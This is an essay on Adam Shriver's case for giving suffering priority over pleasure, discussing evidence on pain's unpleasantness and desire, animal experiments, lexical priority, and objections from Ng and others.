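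Many philosophers would say that suffering is tied to desire by definition. According to what Bain and Brady call the orthodoxy, a pain is unpleasant because the person desires, for its own sake, that it stop immediately. If that is correct, Shriver can defend his first premise without neuroscience. But some defenders of the view also say that an experience is pleasant because the person wants it to continue. Pleasure would then be tied to desire in the same way, which Shriver denies.

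The usual complaint against the orthodox view is that it gets the explanation backwards, since we want a pain to stop because it is unpleasant. If so, the unpleasantness and the desire are different things, and it is an open question whether one can occur without the other. Shriver's position makes most sense if the two are different. He can then say that they always occur together in creatures like us, but he needs evidence for that claim.

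### The opposite of pleasure

Part of the contrast may come from Shriver's choice of words. St. Jules argues that the opposite of pleasure is unpleasantness, not suffering. He thinks our concept of suffering probably includes both unpleasantness and desire, whereas the concept of pleasure doesn't include desire. That would explain why suffering always involves desire and pleasure doesn't.

We could produce the opposite result by choosing different words. Suppose "relishing" means a pleasure that the person wants to continue. Relishing would always involve a desire, while mere unpleasantness might not, so positive experience would seem to have the special connection to desire. A fair comparison would be between pleasure and unpleasantness, or between relishing and suffering.

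This is a good objection to the animal welfare paper, which states Sidgwickian Symmetry in terms of "enjoyment" and "suffering". It has less force against the companion paper, where Shriver asks whether a pain's unpleasantness can separate from the motivation to escape it. St. Jules accepts that the two may be inseparable for physical pain, but he doesn't think the evidence has settled the question.

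Shriver includes desire in suffering mainly because of its effect on attention. The kind of desire he has in mind is largely a mechanism that pulls our attention towards things that matter to us. If an experience were unpleasant but very easy to ignore, he would call it mild suffering at most, and perhaps not suffering at all. A commenter on his post answers that we may be able to ignore a slight discomfort, but as soon as we think about it we want it to stop. This supports Shriver, at least for discomforts we notice. But it also suggests that the desire can vary with our attention while the discomfort stays the same, which would count against the idea that the strength of the desire depends only on the unpleasantness.

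If suffering has two ingredients, each may have its own intensity. One headache might be more unpleasant, while another produces a stronger desire for relief. We would then need a way to combine the two intensities before we could say which headache involved more suffering.

### A patient without an insula

Since 2014, researchers have produced better evidence about which parts of the brain make pain unpleasant. Some of it counts against Shriver's account of the anatomy, but not against the link between suffering and desire.

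Feinstein and colleagues studied a man they call Roger, who had survived a severe brain infection at 28. The infection destroyed about 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate and all of his amygdala, a structure important for emotion. If these areas were necessary for pain to be unpleasant, Roger should have found pain much less unpleasant than other people do.

The researchers put Roger's hand in water at 0°C on four days and asked him to keep it there for as long as he could. He took it out after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for a group of 29 healthy men. His pain ratings reached the top of the scale in three of the four trials. In warm water, he reported almost no pain and left his hand in until the end. Roger was 55 and most of the healthy men were much younger, so we shouldn't read too much into his lower tolerance, but he clearly found the cold water very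 unpleasant.

Feinstein and colleagues think Roger's brain probably reorganised in the decades after the infection, but they point out that if other areas could take over, the lost ones were not strictly necessary. His case is therefore strong evidence against the idea that suffering requires an insula and an anterior cingulate.

Roger's case doesn't show that unpleasantness can occur without a desire to escape. During one trial, he shouted that the water was bad and that he wanted his hand out. He still felt both the unpleasantness and the desire, which is what Shriver would expect if the two always go together, whichever parts of the brain produce them.

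### Mice that stay in the heat

In *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2018) used tiny microscopes mounted on the heads of mice to record individual cells in one part of the amygdala. About a quarter of the active cells they recorded responded to painful heat, cold or pinpricks. When the researchers silenced the cells that had responded to pinpricks, the mice still pulled their paws away from a painful stimulus, but they tended to the paw less and made fewer attempts to escape. On a track that was painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other, these mice spent more time in the painful zones than mice whose cells were working normally.

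Shriver was rightly impressed by this study, which found specific cells where earlier work had pointed to large areas. Its finding is hard to reconcile with Roger, who has no amygdala and finds pain extremely unpleasant, unless his brain adapted or the amygdala matters more in mice. On the question of desire, the study has the same weakness as the earlier animal studies. The mice did less to escape pain, and the researchers inferred that it had become less unpleasant. The mice's intact reflexes show that they still detected the stimulus, but not whether it still felt bad.

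### Rats that seek out shocks

A series of experiments from Berridge's laboratory may be the most promising place to look for unpleasantness without avoidance. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) used laser light to activate cells in the central amygdala of rats whenever the rats encountered a rod that gave electric shocks. The rats repeatedly went back to the rod and shocked themselves.

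Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, produced the same effect by activating only cells that carry a particular dopamine receptor. These rats received about 14 shocks per session, compared with fewer than 2 for ordinary rats, and they climbed over a barrier to get to the rod. Wanting the laser doesn't explain this, because it came on whenever they were within two centimetres of the rod, so they could have had it without touching the rod and getting a shock. They also showed no special attraction to a similar rod that came with the laser but gave no shocks.

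Nguyen and Berridge think it may be more accurate to say that the rats wanted the rod, as an addict might be drawn to a syringe, than that they wanted the unpleasant experience of the shocks. The rats still often flinched when they touched the rod, and they largely stopped touching it on the day the laser was off. This suggests that the shocks still hurt, and the flinches may be a sign that the rats still had some motivation to get away. If so, like Shriver's captive, they had a desire to escape that a stronger desire overrode.

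The experiment is a bigger problem for his claim that the desire to escape grows with the unpleasantness. Ordinary rats spent about 129 seconds of the first day kicking bedding towards the rod, which is how rats defend themselves against a threat. The rats with the laser spent about 13 seconds doing so, despite receiving several times as many shocks. If each shock was as unpleasant for them as for the others, their motivation to protect themselves was much weaker than his claim implies. But the central amygdala can also affect how much pain an animal feels, and Nguyen and Berridge could judge the unpleasantness of the shocks only from how the rats reacted to them.

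## From the asymmetry to the priority of reducing suffering

Shriver's moral argument relies on his claim that the desire to escape suffering grows with its unpleasantness. There is little evidence for this, and the rats that kept returning to the electrified rod count against it. If he is right, though, how bad suffering is for the sufferer would depend only on how unpleasant it is, which is why Shriver writes that suffering has a "fixed amount of disutility". The utility of a pleasure would still vary, because two people who enjoy something equally can want it to very different degrees.

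In his example, one person would get a lot of pleasure from a slice of cake but has no strong desire to eat it, and another badly wants it but wouldn't enjoy it much. Suppose the first person's pleasure is 8 and desire is 2, and the second person's numbers are the reverse. The first person should have the cake if only pleasure matters, and the second should if only desire matters. Someone who thinks both matter needs a way to combine them, and adding or multiplying these numbers gives a tie. Shriver finds it difficult to say with certainty which person would get more utility from the cake.

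Shriver thinks we don't face this problem with suffering. If two people have migraines and there is only one painkiller, the person with the more unpleasant migraine will also have the stronger desire for it to stop, so we don't have to decide whether unpleasantness or desire is what matters. He infers that we can compare suffering between individuals, and that "minimize suffering" therefore makes a more direct moral demand on us than "maximize pleasure".

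This would be an advantage, but a smaller one than Shriver suggests. If Ann and Ben both rate the unpleasantness of their migraines at 5 and their desire for relief at 5, we still don't know that Ann's 5 is the same as Ben's. Mathison raises this difficulty about the scales on which hospital patients rate their pain, though he thinks the scales are useful because they allow vague comparisons between people. If such comparisons are good enough for pain, they may be good enough for pleasure too.

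A fixed value also needn't be large. A stamp has a fixed price, but a painting sold at auction may be worth far more. Similarly, we could know exactly how bad an animal's suffering is without knowing whether it matters more than a pleasure whose value we can only estimate.

Popper called the demand direct for a different reason. In a passage quoted in *Suffering and happiness* (Vinding, 2020), he wrote that suffering makes "a direct moral appeal, namely, the appeal for help", and that there is no similar call to make a man happier when he is doing well anyway. Shriver's claims about desire would help explain this. Everyone who suffers wants relief, whereas someone who misses out on a pleasure may not mind.

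Vinding also discusses the philosopher Christoph Fehige, who thinks we do no good by creating new desires and satisfying them, and that what matters is that people don't have frustrated desires. Combined with Shriver's premise, this view gives a shorter argument for prioritizing the relief of suffering, because relieving suffering would always remove a frustrated desire, while providing pleasure would do so only sometimes. But Fehige's view is controversial, and Shriver doesn't defend it. The argument also wouldn't rule out testing lipstick on animals, since people who long for a new lipstick have a frustrated desire too.

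### Suffering in other mammals

Shriver also needs to show that animals suffer. He thinks there is good reason to believe that at least all mammals suffer similarly to humans, a position he defended earlier in *Minding Mammals* (2006). Sceptics suggest that an animal might show pain behaviour without suffering. Shriver replies that the sensory and affective sides of pain can be separated in other mammals, as in humans. Rats with a damaged anterior cingulate still pull away from a painful stimulus but no longer seem to want to avoid it. If all their pain behaviour were reflex, it would be surprising for damage to an area linked to human suffering to remove the avoidance but leave the withdrawal.

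This is reasonable evidence about rats, and Shriver extends it to bats and whales by analogy. Roger had almost no anterior cingulate left but still found cold water extremely unpleasant, so that area is a poor test of which animals can suffer. If anything, his case is a reason to include more animals. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng would include more. In *Utilitarianism generalized to include animals* (2016), he recommends that in practice we treat it as certain that all mammals, and most if not all vertebrates, have welfare. He points out that if we were 99.9999% sure that other people have feelings, and our doubt about chickens were a thousand times greater, we would still be 99.9% sure about chickens.

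We can know that an animal suffers without knowing how much. A mouse can't rate its pain, and we can't easily compare how hard it tries to escape with how hard a person would.

### Factory farms and laboratories

The usual utilitarian argument against factory farming is that the animals' suffering is far greater than the extra pleasure people get from eating meat instead of vegetarian food. On Shriver's asymmetrical view, one might hold that no amount of pleasure, even for many people, could justify causing intense suffering. The two arguments lead to the same conclusion about farms as they are now. They would lead to different conclusions if a cow suffered intensely for one afternoon and then fed a thousand people who greatly enjoyed the meal, because their pleasure might be greater than the cow's suffering.

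Shriver makes an exception for pleasure that prevents suffering. If somebody would be miserable without meat, that misery has to go into the calculation. He calls the resulting theory asymmetric utilitarianism and applies it to three kinds of animal experiment.

Shriver thinks research on pain, anxiety and disease can be justified if there is a reasonable hope that it will prevent more suffering than it causes. For example, a study might cause 50 animals 300 units of suffering each, a total of 15,000, and have a one in ten chance of sparing 10,000 people 200 units each. The expected reduction is 200,000 units, so the study would meet this condition. Giving extra weight to suffering makes no difference, because it would multiply both totals by the same amount.

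Shriver also allows experiments on pleasures such as enjoying food or music, even though in his view more pleasure can't make up for the suffering the experiments cause. He argues that defects in the brain's pleasure system can make people miserable, as in severe depression, and that we may all need some pleasure to keep from suffering. He admits that nobody yet knows how much we need. If most ordinary enjoyment helps prevent misery, asymmetric utilitarians will have to allow many of the experiments they seemed to forbid.

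Shriver condemns testing cosmetics and other leisure products on animals. Most utilitarians who write about animals also condemn these tests, arguing that the products add very little to human happiness. Shriver objects that these utilitarians must also accept that the tests would be justified if enough people used the product. On the asymmetrical view, he writes, no number of tiny pleasures could ever justify causing suffering.

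Shriver assumes that such products are unlikely to prevent suffering in any meaningful way. But some people buy concealer because their spots embarrass them. The embarrassment is unpleasant and they want it to end, so by his definition it is suffering, though very mild. If concealer spares each user 0.01 units of suffering, the suffering spared across 30,000 users would equal the 300 units suffered by one animal. Shriver could reply that no amount of mild suffering outweighs severe suffering, but nothing in his comparison of pleasure with pain supports that.

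### How many users would be enough

Suppose instead that the product is a lipstick, which gives each user 0.01 units of pleasure and prevents no suffering. Testing it causes one animal 300 units of suffering. If pleasure and pain count equally, 30,000 users balance the harm, since 30,000 × 0.01 = 300. If pain counts triple, it takes 90,000 users. In general, with S for the animal's suffering, p for each user's pleasure and k for the weight on suffering, the number of users needed is:

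N = kS / p

As long as k is finite, N is finite. Even if pain counted a thousand times as much as pleasure, 30 million users would be enough, and a popular brand could reach that. The evidence that bad is stronger than good could therefore raise the number of users needed, but it could never show that no number is enough.

Jeff McMahan discusses a finite trade-off of this kind in *The Ethics of Killing Animals* (2015). On one version of the view that we may eat humanely raised animals, one diner's pleasure can justify only a tiny amount of suffering, but the pleasure of ten diners can justify ten times as much. This still gives animals a lot of protection from suffering.

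Shriver's stronger conclusion requires something like lexical priority, a ranking in which no amount of the lesser value can outweigh the greater one. We would first compare the suffering in each outcome, and consider pleasure only if the suffering was equal.

Shriver himself raises the possibility that pleasure and pain are incommensurable, meaning that we can't measure them on a single scale or trade one for the other. But this wouldn't clearly show that the lipstick test is wrong. If we can't compare the users' pleasure with the animal's suffering, we can't say that the suffering is greater. We would need a further rule, such as never causing suffering unless we can show that something outweighs it, and the case against the test would then depend mostly on that rule.

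One could also put a limit on the total value of pleasure. If all the users' pleasure together could be worth at most 200 units, it could never balance 300 units of suffering. But the value of one person's pleasure would then depend on how many others were already enjoying the lipstick, which is hard to accept for a utilitarian who thinks everyone's pleasure counts equally.

Shriver is inconsistent about how strong his conclusion is. In the abstract, he writes that increased happiness can "never" justify an experiment that causes suffering. In most of the text, he says only that we "might not, even in principle," be justified in making one individual suffer to move many people from mild to intense happiness, though he drops the "might" when he discusses cosmetics.

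Shriver also shifts between claims about intense suffering and claims about suffering of any kind. Suppose an injection that stings a mouse for a few seconds would bring a million people deep and lasting joy. Taken literally, "never" rules out the injection, and I doubt many readers would accept that.

The lipstick case is also a poor test of whether pain has priority over pleasure, because the pleasures in it are tiny and the suffering is large. Many people who think no number of lipsticks could justify torturing an animal would also think no number of soothed itches could, even though soothing an itch relieves something unpleasant. They may therefore be objecting to the difference in size between each benefit and the animal's suffering.

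The lipstick case is also complicated because the tester inflicts the suffering. Woodard warns that when we ask what someone should do, we can mistake a difference between doing harm and allowing it for a difference in value. We could avoid this by imagining an animal that is already ill, and a sum of money that could either pay for its treatment or give 100,000 people a small pleasure. Anyone who finds this choice harder than the lipstick case was probably objecting partly to inflicting pain.

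### Trades within one life and between lives

Shriver thinks it is implausible that pleasure and pain are incommensurable within a single life. People put up with discomfort for the sake of later pleasures, and sometimes decide that a good night out is worth a hangover. Animals make similar trades. Ng mentions a mouse that crosses a strip that gives painful electric shocks to reach a place where its brain's pleasure centre is stimulated. If we can compare pleasure and pain within a life, Shriver has to explain why we can't compare them when they belong to different individuals.

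The person with the hangover chose it and had the fun, whereas the laboratory animal did neither. This difference is a serious objection to using animals in experiments, but it applies equally to research on pain, which Shriver allows and in which animals also suffer for the benefit of others. So he needs a reason to permit making an animal suffer to relieve greater suffering in others, but not to give them pleasure.

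Shriver's argument about fixed and variable utility offers a reason to prioritize reducing suffering. I can consult my own desires when deciding whether a party is worth the hangover. If he is right, suffering can also be compared between individuals, which leaves other people's pleasures as the only part of the calculation without a settled value.

But an unsettled value can still have limits. Suppose each lipstick user's pleasure is worth somewhere between 0.001 and 0.01 units, depending on how much she wants it. At equal weights, it would take between 30,000 and 300,000 users to balance the animal's suffering, so a million would be enough whichever figure is right. No number would be enough only if their pleasure were worth nothing or couldn't be compared with suffering even roughly, and the cake example doesn't show either.

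Popper comes closer to the absolute view. In another remark that Vinding quotes, he denied that pleasure can ever morally outweigh pain, least of all another person's pain. Unlike Shriver, he doesn't make an exception for trade-offs within a life. Mayerfeld's judgement that anaesthesia matters more than an equally powerful joy drug supports a weaker view. It compares one dose of each, so it leaves open whether ten thousand doses of the joy drug would matter more than one dose of anaesthetic.

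Bain and Brady attribute a similarly modest claim to Shriver, that other things being equal, there is more moral justification for removing someone's unpleasant pain than for increasing their pleasure. This is easier to defend than a claim of "never", but the argument from fixed utility doesn't establish it either.

### Ng's objection to ignoring pleasure

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad defends a more extreme view than Shriver's, that only pain matters morally. He holds that each of us can weigh our own pleasures against our own pains, but that nobody can do this for anyone else or for a whole population. Ng's reply to Harnad doesn't discuss Shriver, but some of its objections apply to both views.

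Ng compares a life with 100 units of pain and one unit of pleasure to a life with 101 units of pain and ten trillion units of pleasure. Someone who cares only about pain has to prefer the first life, but Ng chooses the second without hesitation. Shriver can agree with him, because the pain and the pleasure belong to the same life. But suppose the extra unit of pain goes to a mouse and the ten trillion units of pleasure go to people. If extra pleasure can never justify causing suffering to another being, we would have to give up all that pleasure to spare the mouse one unit of pain.

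Ng also asks whether instantly destroying the world would be best if only pain mattered, since that would end all pain. Shriver never denies that pleasure has value, but if preventing suffering always came first, the happiness in good lives couldn't make up for the suffering in terrible ones, and destroying the world painlessly would be an improvement.

In reply to this sort of worry, Vinding says that people who reject symmetry can value things other than pleasure and the absence of pain. Mayerfeld, for example, thinks death is bad partly because it prevents us from completing our projects. Vinding adds that symmetry also has a repugnant implication, that it could be right to kill everyone in excruciating ways if enough happy beings replaced them. This is a fair objection to utilitarians who weigh pleasure and pain equally. But valuing projects for their own sake means giving up the basic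 utilitarianism of pleasure and pain that Shriver starts from.

Shriver could instead limit his claim to cases where we cause suffering for the sake of pleasure, as in his examples of farms and laboratories. He would then have no reason to recommend a painless end to the world. But he would be defending a rule about what we may do to others, whereas a utilitarian would rank the outcomes and choose the best.

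Another of Ng's objections, that we have to compare different individuals' pain, applies more to Harnad than to Shriver. Suppose we can either give every farmed chicken a larger cage or move half of them to free-range farms. Even someone who cares only about pain has to weigh the pain each change would prevent in some chickens against the pain the other would prevent in others. Almost every reform also makes somebody worse off, so if we refused to make such comparisons, a meat-eater could block better conditions for chickens by complaining about the pain of eating less meat. Shriver accepts comparisons of suffering, so he can answer that the chickens' suffering is worse.

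Ng does think we should put more emphasis on preventing pain in practice, because pain tends to reduce our later welfare and harming others causes conflict. He believes these practical reasons have misled many people, including accomplished philosophers, into thinking that pain matters more for its own sake. Effects like these, or the distraction discussed in *Why Pain Matters More than Pleasure for Well-Being*, might turn the animal's 300 units of suffering into 500, but enough users could still balance that.

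### Reception and Shriver's later work

Philosophers have paid little direct attention to Shriver's animal welfare paper. Its PhilArchive record shows almost 3,000 downloads but lists only one work that cites it, an article by Tuija Takala and Matti Häyry in the same issue of the journal. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out Vinding's essay.

Vinding cites Shriver, along with the review by Baumeister and colleagues, as a reason to doubt that happiness and suffering are symmetrical. He also suggests that the two are morally "orthogonal", and pictures relieving suffering as a move upwards and increasing happiness as a move sideways. This picture is meant to fit both people who give happiness a lower lexical priority and people who give it no moral importance. Shriver's evidence might show that pleasure and pain are different kinds of experience, but that wouldn't make them orthogonal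 in this sense, because people can compare very different things. Shriver says they do so when they decide whether a party is worth the hangover.

The essay reappeared in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023), alongside several essays on lexical priority. One of them discusses possible views on whether unbearable suffering has priority over mild discomfort. Shriver would also need to claim that it does in order to deal with the concealer.

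In online discussion since 2014, Shriver has conceded some doubts about the brain evidence but still connects suffering with a desire for relief. His publications have moved on to related topics. His curriculum vitae (Shriver 2021) lists a co-authored article on the "3Rs" (replacing, reducing and refining animal experiments) and another on genetically modifying livestock to improve their welfare.

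His most relevant later work is about which animals can suffer. *The Role of Neuroscience in Precise, Precautionary, and Probabilistic Accounts of Sentience* (Shriver, 2020) outlines three ways of making moral decisions when we are unsure whether an animal is sentient. A probabilistic approach is easy to combine with a finite weight on suffering. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that boiling a prawn causes it 300 units of suffering, and suffering counts triple. The expected harm then equals the loss of 0.0009 units of pleasure, which a pleasant meal would easily outweigh. With lexical priority, even that chance would take precedence over any amount of pleasure, unless we had a separate reason to ignore very small probabilities.
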